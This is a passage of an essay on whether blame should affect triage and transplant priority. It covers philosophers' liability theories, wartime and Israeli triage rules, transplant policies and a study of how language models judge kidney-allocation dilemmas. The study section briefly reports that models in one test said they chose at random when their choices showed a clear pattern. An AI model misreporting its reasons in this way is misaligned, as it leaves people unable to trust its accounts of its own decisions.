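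McMahan argues that the reason to protect an innocent person from a culpable one is impartial, so third parties can act on it too. This matters for rescuers such as an ambulance crew, who are strangers to everyone at the scene and so can't rely on a permission to put their own lives first when deciding whom to help.

### If someone must suffer

Phillip Montague, another philosopher of self-defence, offers a more general argument. Montague (1989), in *Morality of Self-Defense*, treats self-defence as one of many situations in which people face a forced choice between ways of distributing harm. McMahan, who credits him with a version of the idea, develops it roughly as follows:

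1. Someone will suffer harm whatever anyone does.
2. One person's culpable act has made this unavoidable.
3. Justice gives innocent people priority over the person at fault.
4. It is therefore permissible to make sure that the harm falls on the person at fault.

An abstract from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law states a similar principle and adds that the two harms must be roughly proportional. The German rule on people who create traffic risks is also similar. The argument applies only when someone has to suffer, and it is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to want the wrongdoer to suffer.

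The principle that the person who caused a danger should bear the harm works less well when the fault is slight and the harm is great. Suppose a cyclist skips her usual brake check one morning, and her brakes fail on a hill. She will hit a pedestrian and break his leg unless he pushes her into the path of a lorry. It is her fault that one of them must be harmed, but he may not kill her to save his leg. If the collision would kill him, the answer is less clear. McMahan thinks that when two people can't share a harm, even a small difference in responsibility can put all of it on one of them, which here would mean that the cyclist dies because she skipped one brake check.

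Sharing the harm is fairer when possible. If the pedestrian could save both lives by accepting a broken wrist, he probably should. McMahan says something similar about the careful driver's victim. Shannon Brandt Ford argues that a defender should share burdens and risks equally with someone who threatens her through no fault of their own, and that this duty weakens as the other person's fault increases.

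Another difficulty arises when many people are each slightly responsible for a threat. Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, calls people minimally responsible if they bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but aren't culpable, for instance because they made a reasonable mistake. Suppose ten people in a village hall have heard that a murderer is loose. The murderer's innocent twin walks in to ask for a phone. All ten reasonably mistake him for the killer and raise their guns, and he can survive only by killing them all. If we compare him with each of them separately, each is liable and he is not, so he may kill all ten.

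Many people find that hard to accept when the attackers aren't fully to blame. A discount gives a better answer here than it does for murderers. If each of the ten villagers had a weight of 0.2, together they would count for 2 against the twin's 1, so he should not kill them. McMahan's objection to discounts is therefore most convincing when the attackers are fully culpable.

Now suppose the man who walks in is the murderer, unarmed and ready to surrender. He is to blame for the ten people's fear because he escaped, and they are slightly responsible for threatening a man who is no longer dangerous. Montague's principle doesn't apply, because it covers only victims who bear no blame for their own predicament. A rule that puts the harm on the most responsible person would probably put it on the murderer. That seems right, but applying the rule means comparing how much each person is at fault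 and deciding how far back to look.

### The ambulance after the crash

The drunk driver in the ambulance case can't hit anyone else. The crew has to decide whom to help first, and whoever waits will suffer from injuries the crash has already caused.

Sending the ambulance to the pedestrian after the crash neither creates a threat to the drunk driver nor redirects one towards him, whereas forcing his car into a wall beforehand would have harmed him. McMahan distinguishes several ways of moving a harm from one person to another. Creating a new threat, as when a defender shoots someone, is the hardest to justify. Redirecting an existing threat, such as a runaway trolley, is usually somewhat easier. Ducking so that a threat hits someone else may need no special justification, since it normally only allows the harm to happen.

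#### The case for counting his fault

McMahan gives an example in which the culpable act is over but someone is still in danger. A collapse has trapped two miners. Rescuers will arrive in five hours, but if both men keep breathing, the oxygen will run out within three. One of them caused the collapse to kill the other, and he has a small tank that would keep him alive for another two hours. McMahan thinks the innocent miner may take the tank by force, even though this will kill the guilty miner, because it is the guilty miner's fault that one of them must die.

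The first ambulance is like the oxygen tank because the driver is the reason the pedestrian needs it. The crew's choice should be easier to justify than the miner's, since the crew don't have to kill the driver or take anything from him. If a man's fault can justify killing him for his oxygen, the driver's fault can presumably justify making him wait twenty minutes for an ambulance.

It would also be strange if the driver's position improved as soon as his car hit someone. Montague (2010), in *War and Self-Defence*, raises a similar objection to David Rodin's theory that attackers forfeit their right to life. If an attacker regains that right when his attack ends, he regains it whether he changes his mind or succeeds in killing his victim. A rule that ended liability at impact would likewise treat a drunk driver who hit a pedestrian no worse than one who braked in time.

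#### The case against

David Wasserman, to whom Montague was replying in 1989, argues that people need not always sacrifice the more culpable party once he has stopped being the aggressor. He sees a fundamental difference between killing an attacker to stop an attack and killing someone whose past act left you in danger. The crew could accept this and still think that someone who just took an oxygen tank from a murderer did nothing terrible.

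A deeper objection is that liability explains why someone loses a right *not to be harmed*, and the crew isn't proposing to harm the driver. He wants help, and he could lose his right not to be harmed in self-defence without losing his claim to medical care. Quong holds that even culpable attackers keep a humanitarian right, based on urgent need, not to suffer serious harm when others can prevent it with little sacrifice. That would be a good reason to send the driver the second ambulance, but it doesn't settle who gets the first one, because the pedestrian could die if he gets it.

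People can also be at fault for needing rescue and still be entitled to it. In *The Duty to Take Rescue Precautions*, Rulli and Wendler argue that we sometimes have a duty to avoid needing rescue, and they apply this to some uninsured people in the United States. But they start from the fact that American clinicians must give emergency care to everyone, whether or not the patient can pay. This fits the luck egalitarian proposal to make risk-takers pay through fines or insurance while still treating everyone.

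The better answer depends partly on why people become liable. Montague and McMahan base liability on the fair distribution of harm, which applies to an ambulance crew's choices as well as to self-defence. Quong rejects this and bases liability on a failure to respect other people's rights, so his account gives the crew much less reason to consider who caused the crash. Fault seems a reasonable way to choose between patients who would benefit about equally. It is a weaker reason for passing over a driver who would benefit much more, because he would lose more than the pedestrian gained.

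#### Three patients

If fault determines the order, the driver comes last because he hit the other two. The pedestrian goes before the officer because she has more to gain (40 percentage points against 35, on the earlier figures). Since the driver would have gained 60, this order loses as many lives as halving his welfare weight did.

Liability gives stranger results when one of the patients has nothing to do with the crash. Replace the officer with a man across the road who has had a stroke, and who would gain 50 points from going first. The crew can compare the patients two at a time:

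| Comparison | Who goes first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driver (60) and stroke patient (50) | Driver | He gains more, and he didn't cause the stroke |
| Stroke patient (50) and pedestrian (40) | Stroke patient | He gains more |
| Pedestrian (40) and driver (60) | Pedestrian | The driver caused her injuries |

The comparisons go in a circle, so no patient has priority over both others. This couldn't happen if each person had a single welfare weight, because their weighted gains could always be ranked. The crew could break the circle by first ruling out anyone who has endangered another patient, and then choosing the stroke patient, who gains more than the pedestrian. But the driver would then lose his place to someone he never harmed, and anyone writing a dispatch rule based on liability would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

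### What the decision-maker needs to know

The crew would first have to know that the driver caused the pedestrian's injuries. Another car may have hit her first, or she may have collapsed before he reached her. A barman who kept serving him drinks may also have contributed. Theorists disagree about whether such indirect or minor contributions make a person liable, and McMahan thinks that remote causes sometimes do. He would hold an official who wrote the legal arguments that made torture possible partly responsible for it, but he wouldn't hold a mother responsible for a murder just because she gave birth to the murderer.

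If the driver did not know that friends had spiked his drinks, he would be less culpable and, on McMahan's view, liable to less harm. Quong disagrees about the amount of harm. He imagines two men who threaten the same assault, one sober and one mildly drunk because his friends tricked him, and argues that the victims may use the same force against each man.

A driver who aimed at the pedestrian would resemble the attacker with the knife, because both intended harm. A driver who drank and hoped to get home safely is reckless, which is still culpable, but less so. The crew can rarely tell at the roadside whether the driver intended the harm, so a decision that depends on this may have to wait for a court.

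Fault matters only if it is necessary for someone to bear the harm. Montague (2022) argues in *Defending Defensive Targeted Killings* that a defensive killing is permissible only if it is the only way to save an innocent person. A reasonable but mistaken belief that it is the only way can excuse the killer, but it doesn't make the killing permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more forgiving standard, under which an option counts as available only if the defender has evidence for it. Suppose the crew treats the pedestrian first because the driver was at fault, but a second ambulance that nobody expected could have reached the pedestrian two minutes later. If Montague's standard is applied to rescue, the crew acted wrongly but without blame, while under the more forgiving standard they may have done nothing wrong.

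To judge proportion, the crew must compare what the driver would lose by waiting with what the pedestrian would gain. Making him give up 60 points so that she gains 40 may be proportionate, since it is sometimes permissible to make liable people bear more harm than they threatened to cause. If she had only a broken wrist and would survive in either ambulance, leaving him to die would be clearly disproportionate, however drunk he was.

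## What do triage rules say about enemies, offenders and essential workers?

Triage means deciding whom to treat first when there isn't enough help for everyone at once. Most ambulance services have rules for it, so crews seldom have to decide at the roadside whether blame matters. These rules generally require crews to ignore who caused a crash. Some of the strictest rules come from war, where doctors are under the most pressure to put their own side first.

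### The wounded in war

Dominique Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's army, became known for treating the worst wounded first, whatever their rank. Until then, army doctors had kept most of their resources for officers. In *Second thoughts about who is first*, the Israeli psychiatrists Gold and Strous note that Larrey also cared devotedly for wounded foreigners, but they found no evidence that he ever treated an enemy before a less badly hurt Frenchman.

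Modern law can require medical staff to treat wounded enemies and their own soldiers in order of medical urgency. Article 12 of the 1949 *Geneva Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* forbids treating wounded soldiers worse because of their nationality, religion, political opinions or similar criteria. Under the same article, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". Additional Protocol I of 1977 covers civilians as well as soldiers and allows no distinction between the wounded except on medical grounds. The United States and some other states have not ratified it. The World Medical Association, which represents doctors' associations from many countries, holds that medical ethics is the same in war as in peace.

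Soldiers may try to kill an enemy, and once he is wounded, their own surgeons may have to operate on him before the soldiers' own comrades. This fits McMahan's view that people are liable to defensive harm only while harming them would help stop a threat. A wounded man who can no longer fight is hors de combat, and the doctor doesn't have to ask whether his war was just or whether he deserves help.

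NATO's *Military Healthcare Ethics* (2025) tells medics that they may have to treat an enemy before a close friend. In a mass-casualty emergency, medics still set priorities on medical grounds, but they don't always start with the worst hurt, because some patients would die whatever anyone did and the aim is to save as many people as possible. NATO's policy is less clear about whether non-medical reasons can ever count. One clause requires treatment "solely" by clinical need and available resources, while another makes clinical need only the "principal factor" in setting priorities.

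States can also evade the rule without disputing it. According to Chatham House, the health authority in Homs, Syria, ordered hospitals in 2011 to send wounded patients to the military hospital and report them. Wounded rebels who sought treatment would then probably have risked arrest.

### Who gets into a field hospital

Before triage begins, armies use medical rules of eligibility to decide which patients can enter the hospital. These rules list the groups that can receive each kind of care, such as an army's own troops, contractors and local civilians. Under NATO's guidance, staff treat all eligible patients impartially, and they should not normally refuse emergency care for a life-threatening condition if they have the capacity.

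The rules in Iraq and Afghanistan were stricter. In *Saving Life, Limb, and Eyesight*, Gross reports that Coalition hospitals could admit severely injured local people only if a bed was free and Coalition fire had caused the injury. Keeping beds for Coalition soldiers favours patients by affiliation. The condition about Coalition fire looks like a form of liability, since it makes an army responsible for treating the people it injured. But Gross finds no support in international law or military ethics for this kind of liability, and thinks the condition is there for pragmatic reasons.

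Under these rules, detainees were entitled to the same care as Coalition soldiers, so a captured enemy could get better care than an Afghan soldier who had fought beside the Americans.

NATO gives a worked example of the conflict between eligibility and need. A field hospital has two empty intensive-care beds and expects more wounded soldiers within 36 hours. A local girl arrives with burns to her airway from an exploding stove. She will die without intensive care, and no other hospital in the country can provide it. NATO suggests admitting her, provided the commander accepts that dangerous operations may have to stop when the beds are full, or that wounded soldiers may go without intensive care.

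A rough calculation supports this answer. Suppose a bed would raise the girl's chance of survival by 90 percentage points. Suppose also that a soldier has a 50 per cent chance of needing the bed while she is in it, and that it would raise his chance of survival by 60 points. Keeping it empty is then worth 0.5 × 60 = 30 points, against 90 for admitting her. To justify refusing her, the commander would have to give a soldier's welfare more than three times the weight of hers, or show that stopping the operations would cost other lives. If she stayed for weeks and several soldiers needed the bed, the answer could change even if everyone's welfare counted equally.

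### Returning soldiers to duty and treating comrades first

In 1942, military doctors had too little penicillin, so they gave it to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could soon return to combat, before seriously wounded men who would never fight again. Wiggins (2026) describes recent proposals to adopt the same priority in large-scale wars, on the ground that winning quickly saves the most people.

This rule is based on instrumental value. It puts the man with gonorrhoea first because of what he can do, not because he is more important, even if the man with a shattered leg dies as a result. The rule is hard to reconcile with Article 12, since fitness for duty is not an urgent medical reason. Military guidance differs on this. NATO mentions pressure from commanders to treat lightly wounded soldiers first as an example of the conflicting loyalties medics face, while *Military Medical Ethics, Volume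 2*, a US Army textbook, gives military needs absolute priority in cases of military necessity.

In *Caring for Compatriots*, Gross defends the practice only for armies with a just cause. An army that is massacring civilians does more harm the sooner its soldiers recover, so they have no instrumental value of the relevant kind. The law does not address this question because each side usually believes its own cause is just.

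Gross also defends treating comrades first when it has no obvious military benefit. In one of his cases, an American soldier and an allied Iraqi soldier have similar chest wounds, and there is only one chest tube. When he put the case to American military medical staff at a workshop, they chose the American "because he's our brother". Gross argues that soldiers in a small unit owe each other special care, as family members do, and that treating comrades first keeps up morale.

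How much priority a comrade gets depends on the injuries. If they are equal, the comrade goes first. If the comrade has a slight wound and the enemy is dying, medics should stabilise the comrade and then treat the enemy. In cases between these, Gross thinks a medic may sometimes save one comrade instead of two or more strangers, or a comrade's limb instead of an enemy's life. But medics should not abandon an enemy they have already begun to treat.

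The comparison with families only partly fits an army surgeon, who is in some ways like a father and in others like an official allocating hospital care. A father may rescue his own daughter from a burning house before two strangers, but most of us would not let him decide which patient gets a hospital's last ventilator if she were one of them. Gross's argument also implies different choices for medics on opposing sides, since an Iraqi medic should presumably choose the Iraqi. It doesn't apply to a dispatcher or a computer program with no comrades at the scene.

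### Treating an attacker before his victims

In 2008 the Israeli Medical Association, which sets ethical standards for the country's doctors, adopted a clause that gave the victims of a terrorist attack priority over the attacker for treatment. According to Israel Hayom's *Ethics in the face of terrorism*, the clause applied to mass-casualty attacks when staff or equipment were short, and was based on the principle that "charity begins at home".

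In October 2015, during a wave of attacks, Physicians for Human Rights asked the association to remove the clause. It argued that doctors should not have to act as judges. One of its representatives said in +972 Magazine's *Violence sparks medical ethics fight in Israel* that no other code of medical ethics had such a clause. On 1 December, the association's ethics board agreed to remove it. Doctors were to decide whom to treat first by the severity of people's injuries and their chances of survival, even if that put the attacker first.

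The philosopher Asa Kasher, who wrote the Israeli army's code of conduct, objected that doctors could hardly tell a family that their relative had died because a terrorist with slightly worse wounds was treated first. Pini Halpern, an emergency physician who helped write the 2008 guidelines, said he would never refuse to treat an attacker or give him worse care. But if a doctor could save only one person, Halpern thought it should be the victim, whether Jewish or Arab.

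Halpern wanted victims treated before their attacker because the attacker caused the injuries. "Charity begins at home" appeals instead to affiliation, since it suggests putting one's own people first. A doctor who took it literally might treat a Jewish attacker before his Arab victims.

Tami Karni, who chaired the ethics board, argued that doctors at such a scene can easily confuse attackers with victims. A case from that October supports her. During an attack at the Beersheba bus station, people mistook Haftom Zarhum, an Eritrean asylum seeker, for an attacker and beat him. Police still believed he was the attacker when he was on the operating table. He died. A doctor who relied on the police would have treated an innocent man last.

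The change didn't settle what happened in practice. The Jewish Press' *ZAKA Volunteer* (2015) reported that Israel's ambulance service would treat attackers first where the new rule required it, while a volunteer from the rescue organisation ZAKA said he had left a critically wounded attacker until after the Jewish victims. The 2008 clause had never allowed doctors to refuse treatment. But The Jerusalem Post reported that in October 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, the health minister directed public hospitals not to treat captured attackers, arguing that guarding and treating them took resources away from victims and soldiers.

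#### Three arguments for the victims

Gold and Strous offer three arguments for treating victims first when their lives are also in danger:

1. Someone who deliberately kills innocent people doesn't deserve priority (retributive justice).
2. The victims have a stronger claim to society's resources than someone who has just attacked that society (distributive justice).
3. The attacker took the victims' health and has a duty to restore it, so he should bear the cost of waiting (corrective justice).

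One problem with the retributive argument is that punishment should come from a court, after a trial. Gold and Strous reply that the attacker loses only his place in the queue and keeps his right to treatment. But in a real shortage, losing his place can mean death. Gold and Strous add that the rule might deter future attackers, but this seems unlikely for people who already expect to die.

The distributive argument depends on judging people's merit, and Gold and Strous accept that doctors normally can't do this. They think an attack is an exception because everyone can see what the attacker did. But the argument seems to apply to too many cases. If merit towards society sets priority, a doctor who happened to know that an earthquake victim was a tax fraudster should treat him later.

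The corrective argument is the most plausible, since it concerns only the attacker and the people he hurt. Like liability in the ambulance case, it would not lower his priority relative to a stroke patient he didn't hurt. Gold and Strous don't think it is strong enough on its own to override medical need. They limit their exception to acts like terrorism, and exclude unintentional car accidents and most violent crime. The drunk driver would keep his place in the ambulance even on their view.

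Like Montague, they find it odd that an attacker's position should improve once his attack has succeeded. The police could have shot him just before that point, yet moments later he may be entitled to be treated first. But a doctor's rule also has to work when people are sure who the attacker is and are wrong, as in Beersheba.

### Prisoners and organ transplants

Organs are always scarce, and transplant committees have more time than an ambulance crew to look into a patient's past. In the United States, the ethics committee of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), which has long run the national transplant system, advises them not to count a conviction against a patient. UNOS's *Convicted Criminals and Transplant Evaluation* concludes that being a prisoner should not rule a person out "absent any societal imperative", a phrase it leaves undefined. One argument it considers is that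 a court sentences an offender to a particular punishment, such as ten years in prison, and not also to the loss of medical care.

The committee lets transplant teams consider infections, substance abuse and "character disorders" that might stop a patient from taking the necessary drugs. It intends these as facts about prognosis. Once patients are on the waiting list, they should all have an equitable chance of an organ.

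A team that dislikes offenders could still reject them by predicting that they will be unreliable. OPTN's *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy*, a 2021 ethics paper from the national transplant network, reports that some centres won't evaluate prisoners, usually because they fear poor follow-up care. The fear may be reasonable, since prisons can move people or fail to deliver their drugs on time, but these are problems with the prison, and the paper recommends working with prison authorities to provide the care. An AI system trained on these centres' past decisions could learn to reject prisoners even if nobody told it to consider desert.

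### Six months without alcohol

For years, most American transplant programmes required patients with alcohol-related liver failure to stop drinking for six months before joining the waiting list. It is unclear whether this rule was based on prognosis or on blame.

According to *Recent advances in alcoholic hepatitis*, the rule's original purpose was medical, to see whether the liver would recover without a transplant. By the late 1990s most programmes and insurers in the United States required it, although UNOS never formally recommended it. Doctors also came to use it to predict who would start drinking again.

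Both purposes make some sense. *Steatotic liver disease and liver transplantation* reports that when a liver improves after a person stops drinking, the improvement usually begins within three to six months. If the person recovers, the organ can go to someone else. But patients can also worsen or die while they wait. In a Spanish study of 420 patients, 9 per cent left the waiting list because they had improved, and 13 per cent because they had worsened or died.

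The evidence that six months of sobriety predicts later drinking is weak. A review of 22 studies found it to be a poor predictor, though some studies have found otherwise. In another study, patients whose removed livers showed signs of recent drinking survived as long as those without these signs and were no more likely to relapse.

The strongest evidence against a fixed wait concerns severe alcoholic hepatitis, a sudden inflammation of the liver that often kills people within months. *Alcohol-related liver disease and access to liver transplantation* describes a 2011 study in which doctors gave early transplants to selected patients whom drugs had failed to help. After six months, 77 per cent were alive, compared with 23 per cent of similar patients who had no transplant. Most patients like those in the comparison group would therefore die before they could meet the six-month requirement.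 In a later group of 147 transplant patients at 12 American centres, 94 per cent were alive after one year and 84 per cent after three, about as many as after transplants for other diseases.

The 2011 study covered only 26 patients, and doctors had chosen them partly for their family support and commitment to giving up alcohol, so the results don't show that everyone with the disease would do as well. In an older study of alcoholic patients in general, 42 per cent had drunk alcohol within five years of their transplant, though that figure counts any drinking, not just a return to heavy drinking. A rule based on prognosis could therefore still exclude many people, but doctors would assess each person's risk instead of counting months of abstinence.

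Blame has also had some influence. According to *Liver transplantation for alcoholic hepatitis*, one reason for the rule is a fear that giving organs to people with a "self-inflicted disease" would seem unfair to the public and medical staff. In 1991 the doctors Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler proposed giving alcoholics lower priority for livers because they were responsible for not seeking treatment for their drinking. Carl Cohen, Martin Benjamin and colleagues replied that nobody examines the virtue of other transplant patients.

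A hospital that blames nobody might still keep the rule for fear that a scandal would discourage organ donation. Patients would still lose their places because of other people's views about what they deserve. The fear may be exaggerated, since a survey found early transplants less controversial with the public than doctors had expected.

The rule seems to rest on prognosis for patients who can safely wait and might recover. Prognosis can't justify it for patients who will die within six months, so the only reasons left are blame or fear of the public's reaction.

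### Nurses, ventilators and vaccines

In *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (2020), Ezekiel Emanuel, Govind Persad and colleagues proposed that tests, masks, intensive-care beds, ventilators and vaccines should go first to front-line health workers and others who keep essential services running, especially people who are hard to replace. They denied that these workers are more worthy than anyone else, and argued for giving them priority because more patients die if nurses fall ill.

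This argument is much stronger for vaccines than for ventilators. Suppose a nurse who keeps working through a surge of infections saves half a life that nobody else would save. If each percentage point of survival counts as 1 unit, her work is worth 50 units. A vaccine raises her own chance of survival by 1 point and her chance of staying at work by 20 points, so her dose is worth 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11 units, while an older patient might gain only 3. Now suppose she needs a ventilator, which would raise her chance of survival by 40 points, and one ventilated nurse in twenty returns to work before the surge ends. Giving it to her is worth 40 + 0.05 × 50 = 42.5 units, so a patient who would gain 45 should have it instead.

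Emanuel and colleagues recognised that a nurse on a ventilator might not return to work in time to help. They added that giving her priority acknowledges the risks she took to save others, and might discourage staff from staying at home. The first reason is reciprocity, which doesn't depend on her returning to work. It would also justify priority for a nurse who caught the virus on her last day before retirement, but not for a vaccine engineer who worked safely from home. New York State's 2015 guidelines on ventilators had rejected priority for health workers, partly because they were unlikely to recover in time to help and partly because, in a severe shortage, there might be no ventilators left for anyone else.

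Reciprocity already affects who receives organs in Israel, where people who have registered as donors get some priority for transplants. The OPTN paper applies similar reasoning to groups, arguing that a system which accepts organs from noncitizens can't fairly exclude them as recipients. Reciprocity rewards a particular contribution to others and doesn't require judging someone's whole character.

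#### Patients who refused the vaccine

Once vaccines were widely available, some people asked whether those who refused them should have lower priority for intensive care. In August 2021 a task force that advised hospitals in North Texas circulated a memo that would have let doctors consider vaccination status, on the grounds that vaccinated patients were more likely to survive. The group backed away from the memo within days, after the press reported it.

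Prognosis is a poor reason for such a rule. Doctors can measure a patient's oxygen levels and organ function directly, so vaccination status probably adds little. The appeal to fault has two versions. If refusing a vaccine makes people less deserving, an unvaccinated man should also wait longer after a car crash. If he should wait because he helped cause the shortage of beds, that reason applies only while COVID-19 patients are filling them. But each patient's contribution to the shortage is tiny, like the responsibility of each frightened villager in Bazargan's example. Olivia Schuman and colleagues argued in 2022 that doctors should not use vaccination status even to break ties.

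### Responsibility for one's own illness

Philosophers disagree about whether people who made themselves ill have a weaker claim to treatment. Alexander Cappelen and Ole Frithjof Norheim take a luck egalitarian approach to illness, under which everyone who runs a risk should pay for it in advance and get treatment if it turns out badly. Heavy drinkers, for example, might all pay through a tax on alcohol, whether or not they fall ill. This works well when money is short, but the tax can't increase the supply of donated livers.

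Shlomi Segall redefines bad luck as an outcome that it would be unreasonable to expect the person to have avoided. Nobody reasonably expects firefighters to stay out of burning buildings, so his view avoids Anderson's objection about people hurt in dangerous jobs. Heavy drinkers are a harder case. Segall's separate duty to meet everyone's basic needs guarantees them ordinary care, but it doesn't determine who should get the only liver when two people will die without it.

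In a 2018 paper, Julian Savulescu argues that patients should be held responsible only if they had a "golden opportunity" to change, with real help and a clear understanding of the risk, and if the risk they took was unreasonable. A man who turned down free treatment for alcoholism after a doctor warned him about his liver might meet these conditions. Many drinkers would not, because not everyone can get treatment for alcohol use disorder, as *The dual role dilemma of liver transplantation health care professionals* notes. People who refused a free vaccine come closer to meeting the conditions, though some refused because others had lied to them about it.

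Neil Levy is more sceptical, arguing that poverty and stress make self-control harder, so holding people responsible for their health tends to penalise those who are already badly off. He would give more of the responsibility to governments and companies, which can change what people eat, drink and smoke. Even if some patients do have enough control, as Savulescu could reply, a triage officer usually can't find out which ones, and a committee with weeks to decide may mistake the benefits of a stable home and a good lawyer for self-control. This uncertainty is a good reason to use responsibility as a tie-breaker at most, and to leave it out of emergency rules.

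### Which reasons each rule admits

The table compares the rules by the reasons they allow. It has no column for affiliation, although affiliation influences the eligibility rules and is part of Gross's case for treating comrades first.

| Rule | Need | Prognosis | Instrumental value | Reciprocity | Desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12 and Additional Protocol I | yes | yes, as a medical reason | no | no | no |
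| NATO eligibility rules | yes, especially in emergencies | yes | yes, to keep beds for the force | no | no |
| Treating soldiers who can return to duty first | only after fitness for duty | yes, for speed of recovery | yes | no | no |
| Israeli clause, 2008 to 2015 | yes, among victims | yes | no | no | arguably, though liability fits better |
| Israeli rule since December 2015 | yes | yes | no | no | no |
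| UNOS on prisoners | yes | yes | unclear ("societal imperative") | no | no |
| Six months without alcohol | yes, after the wait | yes, but the wait predicts little | sometimes, to protect donation | no | not officially |
| Emanuel and colleagues (2020) | not by itself | yes | yes | yes | no |

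## Do models let a patient's conduct or job decide who is treated?

Under most triage rules, doctors should not consider whether patients are to blame for their illness, but many members of the public would take blame into account. In *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?*, Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2024) asked 445 people to choose between two patients who needed a kidney transplant. The patient not chosen would probably die within a year. Patient A had never drunk heavily, abused drugs or smoked, depending on the version of the scenario. Patient B had done so before being diagnosed, but had since stopped. All three habits can contribute to kidney failure.

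B's doctor expected B to recover as well and live as long as A, so prognosis was not a reason to prefer A. On average, 67.6 per cent of participants gave the kidney to A, 3.2 per cent gave it to B, and the rest chose at random.

Hadi Hosseini, Samarth Khanna and Leona Pierce gave the same cases to language models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without reasoning, and ran each of the 19 configurations on every case in ten separate sessions. Models gave the kidney to A in 9.4 per cent of their choices with reasoning and 24.7 per cent without it. Most of the other choices were random.

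### Agreement about responsibility

Hosseini and his co-authors wanted to know whether the models disagreed with people about blame or only about what should follow from it. They used another of Chan and colleagues' experiments, in which a doctor has already given the kidney to A because of B's habit. In that experiment, 188 people rated B's responsibility for three things from 1 (definitely not responsible) to 5 (definitely responsible).

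| B is responsible for | People | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The habit | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The organ failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not getting the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The models' overall average for the habit was 4.43, almost the same as the human average. But when asked whether it would be unfair for a doctor to choose on the basis of the habit, the models averaged 5.6 on a seven-point agreement scale, while people averaged 3.9, which is about neutral. The researchers call this a judgment-consequence gap, because the models rate B as responsible but don't use that to decide who gets the kidney.

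In the experiment where participants chose who got the kidney, Chan and colleagues also asked whether missing out would be B's fault. People averaged 4.84 out of 7 and models 2.90. The researchers had switched to the word "fault" because they worried that people would interpret "responsible for not getting a kidney" in different ways. It could mean that B's past explains the doctor's decision, or that B has no right to complain about it. The models seem to treat B as responsible in the first sense but less so in the second, so they differ from people on part of the judgment as well as on the choice.

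The difference over the kidney itself may also be smaller than it looks. Both patients would benefit equally, so the people who chose A might only have been breaking a tie, as in the Moral Machine dilemmas. The models' random choices are more informative because they suggest that most models don't use blame even to break a tie.

### What the patient knew and when they stopped

Culpability depends partly on knowledge, so Chan and colleagues told some participants that both patients had known the habit could damage their kidneys. They told a second group that the patients hadn't known but could easily have found out, and a third that the patients had no easy way of finding out. The table compares the first and third groups' ratings, which are out of 7.

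| | People, B knew | People, B couldn't easily know | Models, B knew | Models, B couldn't easily know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is responsible for the habit | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| B is responsible for the kidney failure | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| Missing out is B's own fault | 5.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Choosing by the habit is unfair | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.3 | 6.2 |
| Kidney goes to A | 71% | 62% | 24% | 7.5% |

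Ignorance of the risk changed the models' judgments far more than people's. That seems right for the kidney failure, since it is hard to blame someone for a disease they had no reason to expect. But it seems wrong for the smoking itself, because a man who doesn't know that smoking can harm his kidneys still decides to smoke. People held him just as responsible for smoking whether or not he knew the risk.

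Part of the contrast may come from the design. Each person in Chan and colleagues' experiment saw only one version, but each model saw all of them in a single conversation, which would have drawn attention to the differences. The researchers therefore repeated the test, asking each question in a new conversation. The models still held B much less responsible when B had no access to the information, so the design can't fully explain the contrast.

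People and models both treated a patient who could easily have learned of the risk much like one who knew, at least when choosing who got the kidney. People gave it to A 70 per cent of the time when B could easily have learned of the risk, and 71 per cent when B knew. The law of negligence can similarly judge people by what they should have known.

Three further versions varied who had told the patients that the habit was safe: a third party, another person or an AI agent. The models excused B about as much as if B had never had access to the information, and the source of the bad advice made little difference.

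Stopping the habit also reduced blame, mainly for missing out on the kidney. The models' rating of that blame was 3.81 out of 5 when B carried on after the diagnosis and 2.92 when B stopped. People's rating fell by nearly as much, 0.79 points. Ratings of responsibility for the habit itself barely changed, which makes sense because stopping can't undo the years before.

But in every case where the researchers asked who should get the kidney, B had stopped. A patient who was still drinking would be easier to blame and would probably also have a worse prognosis. B also hadn't hurt anyone else. The drunk driver in the ambulance case caused the pedestrian's injuries, and a model that ignores a smoker's past might still hold those injuries against the driver.

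### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning generally increased the blame that models assigned. Across the seven models tested with and without it, reasoning raised ratings of B's responsibility for missing out by an average of 0.56 points out of 5. It also raised the share of random choices from 81.5 to 88.0 per cent. This increase came mainly from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which chose A in 32.8 per cent of cases without reasoning and 1.7 per cent with it, and GPT-5.4-mini, which went from 58.9 to 46.1 per cent. The other five chose A in at most 5 per cent of cases with or without reasoning, so they had little room to change.

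Three exceptions, Llama-4-Scout, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, also account for about 17 of the 24.7 percentage points in the average for models without reasoning. Llama-4-Scout was harsher than people. It chose A almost every time and never chose at random, while nearly a third of people chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it also gave the kidney to B about a fifth of the time. B had no medical advantage, so neither blame nor equal treatment would explain that choice.

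To see why models chose at random, the researchers read the reasoning or explanations of five models in 450 trials. In 279 of these, the model rated B highly responsible and still chose at random. In 97 per cent of those, it acknowledged B's responsibility and then cited fairness as a reason to set it aside. The two most capable models, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose at random in 98 per cent of trials. The three smaller models did so in 72 per cent, though GPT-5.4-mini lowered that figure considerably.

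This is good evidence that the models hadn't overlooked B's habit, but weaker evidence that fairness caused the choice. A program sorted the explanations by keywords, and almost anyone defending a random choice will mention fairness. For the two GPT models, only explanations written for the reader were available, because OpenAI doesn't release their full reasoning. In the KillBench tests, models often wrote that they were choosing at random when their choices showed a clear pattern.

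### Models that rarely flipped a coin

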